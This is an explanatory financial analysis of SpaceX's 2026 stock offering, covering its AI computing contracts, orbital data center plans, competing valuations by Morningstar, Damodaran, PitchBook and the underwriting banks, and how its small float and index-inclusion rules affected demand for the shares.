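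Even under fairly optimistic assumptions, the contracts account for little of the valuation. If SpaceX kept 30% of the $26 billion as operating profit, it would earn $7.8 billion a year. At 30 times profit, the contracts would be worth $234 billion. That is close to the $250 billion at which the February merger valued all of xAI, but only about a fifth of the $1.13 trillion.

The rest would have to come from more contracts or from SpaceX's own AI products. Chanos expects the products to matter more. In iTiger's *This famed short-seller explains why he's doubling down on his bet*, he said that "the magic and the money" would come from what the chips produce, and he named xAI among the developers that investors should prefer to data center companies. By that reasoning, SpaceX helps its competitors run the better business whenever it rents them chips it could have used profitably itself. But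 renting out the chips is better than leaving them idle as long as Grok has too few customers to fill the data centers.

Chanos said SpaceX was not worth $1.75 trillion on any reasonable assumptions about the next five years. He noted that the company was valued at about 90 times its yearly sales, compared with 14 times for Tesla. He was still reluctant to bet against the shares, and other short sellers also had reason to be wary because they had lost $27 billion on Tesla since June 2021.

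### The $28.5 trillion market

SpaceX told investors that it had identified "the largest actionable total addressable market" in human history, worth $28.5 trillion. A total addressable market is a company's estimate of all the yearly spending it could compete for. SpaceX added up six markets, leaving out China and Russia:

| Market | Size | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| AI applications for businesses | $22.7 trillion | 80% |
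| AI infrastructure | $2.4 trillion | 8% |
| Satellite broadband and mobile service | $1.6 trillion | 6% |
| AI subscriptions for consumers | $0.76 trillion | 3% |
| Digital advertising | $0.60 trillion | 2% |
| Space | $0.37 trillion | 1% |

AI accounts for $26.5 trillion, or 93%, including the advertising market in which X competes. Rockets and satellite internet, the businesses SpaceX was best known for, make up the other 7%.

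SpaceX based the estimate on outside market research and its managers' own calculations. The $22.7 trillion for business applications is about a quarter of the annual output of the world outside China and Russia. Businesses spend far less than that on software, so the number makes sense only if AI takes over a large part of the work that companies now pay people to do, and if companies pay about as much for the AI as for the work it replaces. If competition between AI developers drives prices down, most of the savings will go to their customers, and the market will be much smaller even if AI does all that work.

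The total probably also counts some money twice. Suppose a bank pays $100 for an AI application, and the developer spends $40 of that on rented computing. The bank has spent $100, but adding the application market to the infrastructure market gives $140. A company that supplied both the application and the computing would still collect only $100. SpaceX earns the equivalent of the $40 when it rents computing to Anthropic, which sells to the customer. The Anthropic contract therefore gives SpaceX revenue from the $2.4 trillion infrastructure market while helping a competitor in the $22.7 trillion application market.

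The total is not a forecast because it leaves out how much of each market SpaceX might win, when, and at what profit. The AI segment's 2025 revenue was about 0.01% of its supposed market. A 1% share would bring in $265 billion a year, and a 0.1% share would bring in $26.5 billion, about what Anthropic and Google agreed to pay. An investor can justify almost any valuation by choosing a percentage in that range, and knowing the size of the market doesn't help in choosing one. SpaceX cautioned investors against giving "undue weight" to such estimates.

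### Data centers in orbit

The most ambitious part of the AI plan is to put data centers on satellites, where solar panels get almost constant sunlight. SpaceX has applied to the Federal Communications Commission, the US regulator that licenses satellites, for permission to launch up to a million of them. It expects to begin deploying them "as early as 2028", with about 100 kilowatts of computing power on each early satellite. A million satellites with that much power would provide 100 gigawatts, about 70 times the capacity SpaceX had on the ground in the summer of 2026.

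SpaceX hopes eventually to launch 100 gigawatts of computing capacity every year. It is aiming for 100 kilowatts of computing per metric ton of satellite, so a Starship carrying 100 tons would deliver 10 megawatts. Launching 100 gigawatts would take 10,000 flights a year, or one every 53 minutes. SpaceX says 10 gigawatts a year would still make a good business. That would take 1,000 flights and put 100,000 tons into orbit, almost 40 times what the world launched in 2025.

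The economics depend on the cost of those flights. At 10 tons per megawatt, launch costs work out as follows:

| Cost per kilogram | Launch cost per megawatt |
|---|---|
| $2,700, NASA's figure for the first Falcon 9 | $27 million |
| $185, SpaceX's goal for Starship | $1.85 million |

Data centers on the ground usually cost about $11 million per megawatt to build, and SpaceX's deleted figure for its own was $2.7 million. Orbital data centers are therefore far too expensive at the Falcon launch price. At the Starship price, the launch would cost less than a building, but SpaceX would still have to pay for the satellite, including its solar panels and radiators. SpaceX claims only that its orbital data centers will eventually cost less to deploy than other companies' data centers on the ground. It does not expect the move to space to lower the cost of the chips, which are the largest expense.

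Chanos objects that cheap solar power would save little. *Jim Chanos Says Elon Musk's Orbital Datacenter Goal Is 'Absurd'* (Shaikh, 2026) quotes him putting the cost of electricity at 6% to 7% of what chip owners collect in rent. Even free power would save no more than that. In Finviz's *Jim Chanos Calls Elon Musk's Orbital Datacenter Goals 'AI Snake Oil'*, he urged people to ask the plan's promoters for actual cost figures.

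SpaceX answers that the problem is getting power at all, citing industry estimates that US computing needed 62 gigawatts in 2025, when only 49 were available. If chips sit idle for a year waiting for a grid connection, their owner loses a year of rental income, which is far more than the electricity bill. This is a better argument than the one about cheap energy, but SpaceX's own record weakens it, because a company that can start up a data center on the ground in 91 days has less to gain from building in space than its slower competitors do.

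Several things have to work before any of this produces revenue. Starship has to fly often and cheaply. The satellites need about five times the solar output of SpaceX's V3 Starlink design, and much larger radiators because there is no air to carry heat away. The chips have to survive the launch and run for years without repairs, since SpaceX does not plan to service them in orbit. SpaceX also needs enough chips, and it plans to make some of them in Terafab, a venture with Tesla and Intel. When it went public, however, it had only a general framework with Tesla, without a schedule or a budget.

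SpaceX warned investors that many of its plans, including this one, involve "unproven technologies or technologies that do not exist" and may never be commercially viable. It also said it might be impossible to determine when it would reach its 100-gigawatt goal. Investors who bought shares in June were paying for a business that would have no revenue for at least a year and a half, and probably no large revenue for much longer.

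### How AI overtook Starlink

The contracts on the ground changed SpaceX's results within months. AI revenue tripled in the second quarter and almost tripled again in the third, when SpaceX renamed the segment Super Intelligence. The results, in billions of dollars, were:

| | 2025 | First quarter 2026 | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.20 | 0.82 | 2.56 | 7.56 |
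| Operating profit or loss | −6.36 | −2.47 | −1.26 | About 0.4 to 1.0 |
| Capital expenditure | 12.73 | 7.72 | 15.8 | 16.44 |

AI's third-quarter profit is an estimate. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports an operating profit of $2.79 billion for the whole company and $2.37 billion for Connectivity, which leaves $0.42 billion for AI and Space together. AI earned all of that if Space broke even, or almost $1 billion if Space lost as much as it did in the second quarter.

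AI revenue in the third quarter was $7.56 billion, well above Connectivity's $5.25 billion and about $1.1 billion more than analysts had expected. Most of the increase since the spring came from renting out computers. In the second quarter, SpaceX received $1.6 billion from cloud customers, apparently nearly all of it from Anthropic. The Next Web reports that a single unnamed customer, probably Anthropic, provided 19.5% of the company's total revenue. In the third quarter, Anthropic's full fee was $3.75 billion, about half of all AI revenue.

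The segment's own products brought in a little under $1 billion in the second quarter. If they did about the same in the third, about $2.9 billion more came from other sources, probably mostly Google's reduced fees and the newly acquired Cursor. SpaceX bought Cursor with new shares, so any growth from Cursor is worth less to existing shareholders than the same growth in Grok would have been.

These results make the June price easier to defend. If AI's estimated third-quarter profit continued for a year, the segment would be worth between $170 billion and $380 billion at 100 times profit, the generous multiple used for Starlink. In June, the segment had no profit, so it could not be valued this way. But 100 is a very high multiple for a business that gets half its revenue from one customer who can leave on 90 days' notice.

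The growth was also expensive. In the first nine months of 2026, the segment spent $40 billion on equipment and buildings, while its revenue was $10.9 billion. If the equipment lasts five years, that spending alone will add $8 billion a year to the segment's costs. Some of this cost had probably not yet reduced third-quarter profit, because companies usually start recording depreciation only when equipment goes into service.

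Analyst Craig Moffett argues that SpaceX will need customers outside the technology industry to justify building on this scale, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). SpaceX did not disclose its customers' industries in its third-quarter filing, or how much revenue came from outside technology. Its two largest known customers, Anthropic and Google, both develop AI models, so a drop in spending by AI developers could affect both contracts at once.

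## Estimates of what the company was worth

Most of SpaceX's price depended on an AI business with almost no record of profit, so valuing the company required forecasting many years ahead. Independent analysts' estimates around the time of the offering differed widely. Morningstar's was less than half of the offering's $1.77 trillion valuation, while PitchBook thought that even $2.5 trillion might be reasonable.

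### Comparing the price with sales

The quickest way to value a company is with a multiple. An analyst divides the company's valuation by its yearly profit or revenue and compares the result with the same figure for similar companies. SpaceX made a loss in 2025, so analysts mostly used the price-to-sales ratio. The offer price valued SpaceX at $1.77 trillion, about 95 times its 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion.

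Published ratios vary widely because their authors used different valuations and different years:

| Ratio | Valuation | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | $1.79 trillion, at the offer price | $37.5 billion, forecast for 2026 |
| 67 | Probably $1.25 trillion, from the February merger | $18.67 billion, 2025 |
| 94 | $1.75 trillion, the rounded target | $18.67 billion, 2025 |
| 105 | $2 trillion, in early July | About $19 billion, 2025 |
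| 112 | $1.75 trillion | $15.6 billion, 2025 estimate without X |

The lowest estimate is in *SpaceX Update* by PitchBook's Granda (2026), who expected revenue to double in 2026. The highest is in *To Trillion(s) and Beyond*, which Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, wrote before SpaceX published its accounts. Some reports give the ratio at the offer price as 67, but that figure is based on the older merger valuation.

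*One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors* (Owens, Sharma et al., 2026), Morningstar's main report on the offering, compares SpaceX's ratio of 94 with those of other technology companies when they went public. Microsoft's was 4, Google's 12, Tesla's 17, Amazon's 18 and Meta's 22.

A high multiple shows that buyers expect a lot of growth, but not whether they are wrong. In his second valuation, *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation*, Damodaran calls it "lazy and unconvincing" to reject SpaceX just because of its losses or its multiple. He points out that investors who follow that rule end up owning only mature and declining companies. He thinks a critic should instead say which market will be smaller, or which profit margin lower, than SpaceX expects.

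### Valuing each business separately

A single multiple is a poor fit for a company that launches rockets, sells internet access and rents out computers, so Granda valued each business separately and added up the results. He collected the multiples of listed companies in each industry, ranked them, and applied them to his 2026 revenue forecasts for SpaceX.

He did this once with ordinary multiples and once with multiples adjusted for growth. To make the adjustment, an analyst divides a company's multiple by its growth rate. If a company growing 20% a year sells for 10 times its revenue, for example, one growing 60% a year would sell for 30 times. Some of his results, in billions of dollars, were:

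| Multiple used | Launch | Starlink | AI computing | X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, median | 36 | 59 | 187 | 8 | 289 |
| Growth-adjusted, median | 27 | 455 | 1,185 | 8 | 1,674 |
| Growth-adjusted, 75th percentile | 58 | 886 | 1,670 | 14 | 2,627 |
| Growth-adjusted, highest | 76 | 1,798 | 2,970 | 16 | 4,860 |

The highest total is 17 times the lowest, although every row uses the same revenue forecasts. SpaceX has few close competitors, so the valuation depends largely on which companies it is compared with. The ordinary revenue multiples of Starlink's supposed peers have a median of 4 and a maximum of 195.

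The growth adjustment also makes the AI business look more valuable than it is, raising the median value of AI computing from 11 times 2026 revenue to 73 times. AI revenue was growing extremely fast in 2026 because revenue from the Anthropic and Google contracts was starting from zero. The same contracts can't produce that growth again, so a multiple of 73 makes sense only if SpaceX keeps finding new ones on the same scale.

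Granda valued launch and Starlink together at about $1.5 trillion. He placed both near the top of their peer groups, citing Starlink's high profit margin and its share of the company's cash. On June 17, when SpaceX's market value was about $2.5 trillion, he called the price "full but not unhinged". But he warned that his multiples did not account for how much SpaceX was spending, and that the shares would look much more expensive if investors started to judge the company by its cash flow.

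### Adding up future cash

A discounted cash flow valuation deals with spending directly. It adds up the cash a business is expected to produce after paying for its equipment, and counts later and riskier cash for less:

Value = F₁/(1 + r) + F₂/(1 + r)² + … + Fₙ/(1 + r)ⁿ + T/(1 + r)ⁿ

Here F is the free cash flow in each year, r is the discount rate (the yearly return investors require for the risk), and n is the number of years in the detailed forecast. T is the terminal value, the worth of the business at the end of that forecast. If cash flow then grows at a steady rate g forever, T = Fₙ₊₁/(r − g). To get a value per share, the analyst adds the company's cash, subtracts its debt and divides by the number of shares.

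Small differences in the discount rate can greatly change the estimated value of a company whose profits are far in the future. Damodaran used 8.37%, falling to 8.25%, and Morningstar used 9.3%. If a hypothetical business produced $100 billion of cash in its eleventh year, growing by 4% a year after that, the cash from the eleventh year onward would be worth about $1.05 trillion today at Damodaran's rates and $775 billion at Morningstar's.

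Damodaran's discount rate is close to the median for US companies, which seems low for a company that depends on untested technology. He argues that most of SpaceX's risks are specific to the company, so investors who own many stocks can largely diversify them away. He also thinks surprises are more likely to be good than bad.

Damodaran began by forecasting each business in 2036. He expected SpaceX to have 70% of a $100 billion launch market and 75% of a $160 billion market for satellite internet. He added $50 billion of revenue from businesses that might not exist yet, such as space travel. This produced a value of $1.22 trillion. He then ran 10,000 simulations with varying assumptions, and the median value was $1.29 trillion. A valuation of $1.75 trillion was within the simulated range, but he thought it left buyers with little or no room for gains.

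In response to the public filing, he doubled his forecast for AI revenue from $80 billion to $160 billion but cut its operating margin from 45% to 25%. AI's forecast yearly operating profit therefore rose only from $36 billion to $40 billion, and SpaceX would have to invest more to earn it. He again valued the business at $1.22 trillion, or about $1.3 trillion ($100 a share) including the IPO proceeds.

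Damodaran published his spreadsheet, and capefearadvisors criticized it for assuming that the company had no chance of failing. Assuming a 10% chance of a failure that left shareholders with nothing from the business would lower his value per share by about $9. That alone would not change his conclusion that $135 was too much.

Morningstar dealt with the risk by valuing three possible futures for AI and weighting them by probability. All three assume that Starship becomes largely reusable and flies almost daily by 2035. They differ mainly in how well data centers in orbit work:

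| | No Go | Minimum viable product | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 43% | 50% | 7% |
| Data centers in orbit | Abandoned around 2028 | Useful for some tasks | Cheaper to run than those on the ground |
| AI revenue in 2035 | $8 billion | $75 billion | $253 billion |
| Value of the AI business | −$82 billion | $284 billion | $1.37 trillion |
| Value of SpaceX per share | $41 | $70 | $154 |

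The weighted average is $63 a share, or about $830 billion. The $780 billion figure that Quartz (2026) reported on June 2 excludes the company's cash and debt. In the Moonshot case, SpaceX would be worth $1.97 trillion, and each share would be worth 14% more than the offer price.

Morningstar calculated that these scenarios give $135 a share only if an investor puts the probability of Moonshot at 77% and rules out No Go. Even raising Moonshot from 7% to 25% and lowering No Go by the same amount gives only $84 a share.

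The Moonshot figures may be too high. Owens and colleagues describe 59,000 satellites with 100 kilowatts of computing each, or 5.9 gigawatts in total, but they base their revenue forecast on 11.6 gigawatts. Unless many of the satellites are about twice as powerful, revenue from orbit in this best case should be roughly half what they forecast.

Morningstar gave no value to SpaceX's other projects, including making its own chips and settling Mars. It described the $72-per-share difference between its estimate and the offer price as what buyers were paying for a chance to share in those projects. Across all shares, that comes to more than $900 billion.

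### Where the estimates differ most

Morningstar's base case and Damodaran's second valuation can be compared directly. The Damodaran column assumes that he left his forecasts for future businesses unchanged:

| | Morningstar, 2035 | Damodaran, 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and Starlink revenue | $103 billion | $190 billion |
| AI revenue | $75 billion | $160 billion |
| Revenue from future businesses | None | $50 billion |
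| Total revenue | $178 billion | $400 billion |
| Operating margin | 45% | 40% |
| Operating profit | $80 billion | $159 billion |
| Discount rate | 9.3% | 8.37%, later 8.25% |
| Value per share | $70 | About $100 |

Damodaran expects about twice as much profit as Morningstar, and slightly more than half of the difference comes from launch and Starlink. His launch forecast of $70 billion is especially bold, at 17 times what the Space segment earned in 2025. The two valuations are closer than the profit forecasts, partly because Morningstar expects rapid growth to continue after 2035, with revenue reaching $510 billion by 2045.

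The disagreement with the banks that sold the shares was much larger and mostly about AI. Goldman Sachs projected SpaceX revenue of $474 billion in 2030, and Morgan Stanley projected $330 billion. Revenue would have to grow 91% a year from 2025 to reach the first figure and 78% a year to reach the second.

Goldman forecast that SpaceX would have revenue of $474 billion in 2030. If launch and Starlink brought in $100 billion of that, about what Morningstar expected from them in 2035, AI would have to supply the other $374 billion. That is nearly 12 times the $32 billion of AI revenue that Morningstar expected for 2030 in its best case, called Moonshot. This gap affects the valuations more than any plausible difference in margins or discount rates.

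### The banks' price targets

Analysts at the underwriting banks could not publish research on SpaceX until 25 days after trading began, and most published on July 7. They gave price targets, which are forecasts of where a share will trade in 12 to 18 months, so a target should be somewhat higher than an estimate of what the share is worth now. For an investor who requires a return of 10%, a target of $225 in a year is worth about $205 today.

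Seventeen of the underwriters published price targets, according to *SpaceX stock falls back to earth* (Tully, 2026). The median was $225, the lowest was $190, from Stifel, and the highest was $800, from Raymond James. FNNews (2026) describes the $800 as a 12-month target, while Tully treats it as a forecast for 2031. The date matters because an investor who wanted a 10% annual return would pay only about $500 now for a share worth $800 in five years.

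Axios' *Why Wall Street is bullish on SpaceX* (2026) reports a higher consensus of about $247, from a survey of 21 analysts by the data firm FactSet. If that is a simple average of 21 targets, excluding Raymond James's would lower it to about $219.

Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies IPOs, told Tully that the analysts seemed to be copying one another in a way that looked "pretty mechanical." He thought they took the current price, added a large increase similar to everyone else's, and avoided standing out.

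The price targets support his view. Nine of the 17 were between $200 and $225, and another five were between $235 and $250. Analysts who use the same information often reach similar answers, but SpaceX was so hard to value that independent forecasts should have differed much more.

The two lead banks disagreed. *Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley split on SpaceX stock by $1 trillion* (Cabili, 2026) reports price targets of $205 from Goldman and $300 from Morgan Stanley. Goldman's target was almost a third lower even though its revenue projection was 44% higher. Goldman may have expected thinner margins, applied a higher discount rate or cut its projection before July. If it did none of these, its revenue forecast had little to do with its target.

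The banks also had a reason to be optimistic, because they earn fees for raising money. Morgan Stanley forecast that SpaceX would need about $84 billion of outside money a year from 2027 to 2034, or $672 billion in total. Goldman expected it to borrow about $270 billion between 2026 and 2030. Axios notes that an analyst who told clients to sell could cost an employer many millions of dollars. Tully found no neutral or negative rating among the underwriters. According to FNNews, the exception that day was the research firm MoffettNathanson, which published a negative view.

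The banks' forecasts could be right despite their conflict of interest, and the banks were open about the need for cash. Morgan Stanley called access to capital one of the greatest risks to its forecasts. But Damodaran had predicted in his first post that buy recommendations would far outnumber other recommendations, and that analysts would justify them with distant revenue forecasts and carefully chosen peer groups.

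The optimists' best argument is that SpaceX's businesses help pay for one another. Bank of America's analysts described a "powerful flywheel", in which cheap launches support Starlink and Starlink's cash pays for more infrastructure. Starlink's profit was growing quickly, and the Anthropic and Google contracts showed that large AI developers would pay to use SpaceX's computers. Granda estimated that the company could collect nearly $60 billion a year if it rented out all 1.5 gigawatts of computing capacity it planned to build.

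This argument is stronger for Starlink than for AI. Granda viewed SpaceX more favorably than Morningstar did, but still called the part of the price that depended on AI "real but fragile". He thought it relied on a continuing shortage of computing capacity, because SpaceX was losing the race to build the best models.

### Working backward from $135

Instead of forecasting SpaceX's revenue, an investor can ask how much it would need to justify the offer price. This takes four assumptions:

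- The investor wants a return of 10% a year from June 2026 to the end of 2035.
- At the end of 2035, the shares sell for 25 times that year's profit.
- SpaceX keeps 30% of its revenue as profit after tax, which is roughly what Damodaran's operating margin implies.
- It pays no dividends and issues no more shares.

A valuation of $1.77 trillion that grows 10% a year reaches about $4.37 trillion after nine and a half years. If the company is then worth 25 times its yearly profit, that profit is $175 billion, which at a 30% profit margin requires revenue of about $580 billion. To reach that, SpaceX's revenue would have to grow by 41% a year for ten years.

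The answer changes as follows when one assumption changes and the others stay the same:

| Change | Revenue needed in 2035 |
|---|---|
| None | $580 billion |
| Profit margin of 20% | $870 billion |
| Profit margin of 40% | $440 billion |
| Price of 20 times profit | $730 billion |
| Price of 35 times profit | $420 billion |
| Required return of 8% | $490 billion |
| Required return of 12% | $690 billion |
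| Number of shares grows by 2% a year | $700 billion |

The profit margin makes the most difference over these ranges and is one of the hardest numbers to predict. It depends on whether SpaceX becomes mainly a satellite internet company, which can have very high margins, or mainly a company that rents out AI chips, which probably can't. The last row matters too, because SpaceX planned to pay for acquisitions with shares and needed a lot of outside money.

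Morningstar's Moonshot case has total revenue of about $356 billion in 2035, and Damodaran forecasts $400 billion for 2036, both well short of $580 billion. Goldman projects almost that much by 2030, after which growth of about 4% a year would be enough. Someone who believed Goldman's numbers and thought SpaceX could keep 30% of the revenue as profit should have considered $135 cheap.

Owens and colleagues also worked backward from the price. Using their 9.3% rate and a multiple of 25, they found that SpaceX would need an operating profit of $227 billion in 2035, 60 times what it earned outside AI in 2025. A June article by Tully (2026) was headlined *SpaceX needs to grow at a rate no company has ever achieved*.

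### Which forecasts 2026 has already tested

Granda's revenue forecasts for 2026, which seemed bold in June, now look too low. All figures are in billions of dollars:

| | Forecast for 2026 | First nine months | Needed in the fourth quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space | 5.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Connectivity | 14.5 | 12.8 | 1.7 | 5.3 |
| AI, including X | 17.9 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 7.6 |
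| Total | 37.5 | 27.1 | 10.4 | 14.6 |

SpaceX will beat the total easily unless its revenue drops sharply. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, revenue for the year will be nearly $42 billion.

Morningstar's AI forecast has fared worse. It expected AI revenue of $23 billion to $24 billion in 2027 in all three scenarios. In October, SpaceX told investors to expect total revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion in the first quarter of 2027, according to 金融界's *大行评级｜花旗：上调SpaceX目标价至240美元，重申“买入”评级* (2026), a report on a note by Citi. Analysts had expected about $23 billion for the quarter. If Starlink and launch account for $7 billion or $8 billion of the total, AI would bring in more in that quarter than Morningstar had forecast for the whole year.

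Morningstar mistakenly tied AI's long-term value to data centers in orbit. None of its scenarios allowed for a very large computing business on the ground, which SpaceX has started to build. The 7% probability of success in orbit could still be right.

If SpaceX meets its guidance and stays at that level, its revenue in 2027 will be about $140 billion. Revenue would then need to grow by 33% a year to reach Morgan Stanley's figure for 2030, by 50% a year to reach Goldman's, or by about 19% a year to reach $580 billion in 2035. That last rate is much lower than the 41% needed when buyers invested in June, but computing rented to other AI companies may never earn a 30% profit margin.

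SpaceX's record is a reason to treat its guidance with caution. Granda checked 41 past commitments with known outcomes and found that the company had eventually met 66% of them, but only 17% on time. The late ones were 2.2 years behind schedule on average. At Morningstar's discount rate, a two-year delay to all of a company's future cash flows reduces its value by 16%. Granda also lists a roadshow target of 25 million Starlink subscribers by the end of 2026, which SpaceX will almost certainly miss, since Starlink had only 13.6 million at the end of September.

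Banks raised their targets after the third-quarter results, though by very different amounts:

| Bank | Before the results | After the results |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan | $240 | $500 |
| Morgan Stanley | $300 | $300 |
| Citi | $200 | $240 |
| UBS | $210 | $230 |
| TD Cowen | $200 | $224 |

JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and UBS all published on October 21, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)业绩大超预期！小摩目标价翻倍至500美元 大摩、瑞银看好长期前景* (2026). The TD Cowen figures come from Edgeman's *SpaceX (NASDAQ:SPCX) Price Target Raised to $224.00* (2026). In July, JPMorgan was one of four banks with a target of exactly $225. Its new target implies a valuation of more than $6.5 trillion, so Ritter's complaint that analysts avoid standing out no longer applies to JPMorgan.

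Two targets from November were lower. Bernstein kept its target at $268, according to dpa-AFX's *ANALYSE-FLASH* (2026). China Renaissance started its coverage with a target of $194.20, according to Walen's *China Renaissance Begins Coverage on SpaceX (NASDAQ:SPCX)* (2026). Citi also raised its forecast of 2027 earnings from $2.14 to $3.25 a share. The offer price is about 42 times the new forecast, compared with 63 times the old one.

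Morningstar also raised its estimate, but *SpaceX Earnings* (Owens, 2026) still called the shares "significantly overvalued" on October 21, the day after they closed at $147.79. A week later, a second *SpaceX Earnings* article (Owens, 2026) attributed the increase to data center growth and questioned how long the revenue from the data centers would last.

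## Who could buy, and how index rules added demand

Morningstar's analysts thought SpaceX was worth less than half of its offer price, but they expected the shares to rise at first. Few shares were for sale, and index funds would soon have to buy some regardless of price.

### A float of less than 5%

SpaceX sold 4.2% of its shares in the base offering, or 4.9% with the over-allotment option. Some news reports, including one on the website of the exchange operator Euronext, gave a float of about 7%. That figure leaves out Class B shares, which don't trade on an exchange. The base offering was 7.5% of the Class A shares.

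As in the bakery example, a company can get a higher price by selling fewer shares. Suppose a larger company has 1 billion shares, and investors' demand looks like this:

| Price | Shares investors would buy |
|---|---|
| $100 | 200 million |
| $125 | 150 million |
| $150 | 100 million |
| $175 | 50 million |

If 200 million shares are for sale, the price must be $100 or less for all of them to sell. If only 50 million are for sale, the price can be $175, because only the keenest investors need to buy. The company's market capitalization is then $175 billion instead of $100 billion.

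Short sellers can counteract this by borrowing shares and selling them, which adds to the supply. But they need shares to borrow, and most of SpaceX's were under lock-up. Pathmanathan and colleagues report that fewer SpaceX shares were available to borrow in the first few weeks than is typical after a large IPO.

US exchanges generally require a minimum number and value of publicly held shares, not a percentage of the company, and a $75 billion offering easily meets those minimums. Reports that the SEC normally requires a float of at least 10%, and that SpaceX got a waiver, probably stem from confusion with a former rule of the Nasdaq-100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange. Nasdaq introduced that 10% rule in June 2024 and dropped it for all companies on May 1, 2026, so SpaceX did not need a waiver from it (Nasdaq, 2026).

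### Who got the shares

Press reports before the sale said up to 30% of the base offering, or $22.5 billion, would be reserved for individual investors. They ended up with about 20%, or $15 billion, which was still far above the 5% to 7% they usually get in a US IPO. Facebook, now Meta, gave individuals 25% of its 2012 IPO, but that came to only about $4 billion.

Americans could order shares through Charles Schwab, Fidelity, Robinhood, SoFi and E*Trade. Fidelity cut its minimum account balance from $100,000 to $2,000, and Robinhood and SoFi had no minimum.

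SpaceX also sold to individuals in Australia, Canada, Japan, Britain, Switzerland and seven other European countries. For those seven, which included Germany, France and Spain, SpaceX's European prospectus capped these sales at 55,555,555 shares, a tenth of the base offering. Buyers there almost certainly got fewer, since the cap was half of what individuals received worldwide. SpaceX could sell any unsold shares elsewhere.

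In Britain, more than 100,000 people ordered almost $1 billion of stock and received $364 million. Anyone who ordered up to $2,700, or 20 shares, got the full amount, while people who ordered more got only part of their order. Overall, British buyers received more than a third of what they ordered, compared with about a sixth for individuals worldwide.

The shares set aside for employees and executives' picks came to about 28 million at most, worth $3.75 billion.

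Robin Wigglesworth, an editor at the Financial Times, argued that a company usually gives ordinary investors a much larger allocation when professionals won't buy at its price. The reported orders don't support that explanation for SpaceX. Institutions ordered about $160 billion of stock when roughly $60 billion was available to them. Even if they wanted only half of what they ordered, they would have bought all the stock available to them.

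Bloomberg reported in June that the underwriters had rejected orders from Hong Kong and mainland China, including those from private banking clients, because of export controls on sensitive technology and other regulatory risks.

Several banks and brokers also reportedly warned that clients who had sold shares soon after earlier IPOs might get none in this one, and some brokers restricted resale for 15 or 30 days. The main index funds bought their shares within 25 days of the listing, so customers under a 30-day restriction could not sell to them.

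British data suggest that most individual investors did not sell quickly. At the broker Hargreaves Lansdown, only 8% of customers who took part in the IPO sold on the first day, and 80% still held their shares four weeks later. If individuals everywhere had kept all of their roughly 111 million shares, about 528 million would have been left for other investors to trade.

### Why index funds have to buy

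A stock index is a list of companies with a weight for each. An index fund aims to match the index's return by holding the same shares in roughly the same proportions. If the index included SpaceX and the fund didn't, their returns would differ whenever SpaceX did better or worse than the other companies. So when an index adds a company, the fund's manager buys the shares even if they look expensive.

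Most broad indexes limit how much index funds must buy by weighting companies by the value of their float instead of their full market capitalization. When SpaceX joined the CRSP US Total Market Index, it was worth $2.4 trillion, but its float was worth $109.2 billion. According to Morningstar (2026), which bought CRSP in February, SpaceX therefore had a weight of 0.15% and ranked 106th in the index. Funds that track the index hold more than $2 trillion, so they needed about $3 billion of SpaceX shares, or 2.7% of the float.

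If SpaceX had sold twice as many shares at the same price, index funds would still have needed the same percentage of the float. The company's index weight would have doubled, so the funds would have bought twice as many shares from a float twice as large.

### What each index provider decided

By the time SpaceX listed, the main indexes had these rules for very large IPOs:

| Index | Earliest entry | Rule for small floats | When SpaceX joined |
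|---|---|---|---|
| CRSP US Total Market | After 5 trading days | A float worth about $3.3 billion is enough | June 22 |
| Russell 1000 | After 5 trading days | At least 5%, with 12 months to reach it | After the close on June 26 |
| MSCI standard indexes | After 10 trading days | Normally 15%, with an exception for large companies | June 29 |
| Nasdaq-100 | After 15 trading days | No minimum, but a limit on the weight | July 7 |
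| S&P 500 | After 12 months | At least 10% | Not eligible before June 2027 |

#### Nasdaq

SpaceX wanted to enter indexes quickly. The Wall Street Journal's *Stock Indexes Are Divided on Rules for Megacap IPOs* says SpaceX's advisers contacted major index providers to discuss how it and other startups might join sooner than normal. In March, Reuters cited unnamed people who said SpaceX had made early entry to the Nasdaq-100 a condition of listing on Nasdaq. The New York Stock Exchange was competing for the listing but couldn't offer early entry, because only companies listed on Nasdaq can join the Nasdaq-100.

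In February, Nasdaq asked for comments on new index rules. It adopted them on March 30 and put them into effect on May 1, and SpaceX chose Nasdaq on May 15. The timing fits the Reuters account. It also shows a conflict of interest, since Nasdaq wrote the index rules and was trying to win SpaceX's listing.

Under the old rules, a newly listed company had to wait at least three months to join the index, and then until there was a vacancy or the next annual revision. A newly listed company among the 40 largest can now join after 15 trading days. Nasdaq checks its size on the seventh day and announces its entry on the tenth.

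Nasdaq also changed how it weights companies with small floats. The Nasdaq-100 normally weights a company by the value of all its listed shares, including those insiders hold. The new rule limits that value to three times the value of the float. When SpaceX joined, its float was worth about $102 billion, so the limit was about $307 billion. Without the limit, the index would have counted all of SpaceX's Class A shares, worth about $1.2 trillion.

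Critics said the multiplier exaggerated SpaceX's weight, while Nasdaq called it a more conservative limit than before. Index funds had to buy three times as much SpaceX stock as they would have if the index had used float alone. As Nasdaq says, the new rule does reduce the weight of companies with floats between 10% and 33%. But it relaxed the requirements for SpaceX, which the old 10% minimum would have kept out of the index.

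Nasdaq had first proposed a multiplier of five. In its summary of comments, Nasdaq (2026) says that institutional investors mostly supported the new rules, some respondents wanted a lower multiplier, and several individuals sent nearly identical objections. Members of the public also wrote to the SEC. One form letter, *Letter Type C*, objects that retirement savers would have to buy such shares before the market had settled on a price, and asks for a study of the effects.

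#### CRSP and Morningstar

CRSP had been adding large IPOs after five trading days since 2017, but its minimum float percentage would have excluded SpaceX. A change that took effect on April 27 added a test based on the dollar value of a company's float (CRSP, 2026). The threshold was about $3.3 billion, and SpaceX sold shares worth more than 20 times that amount.

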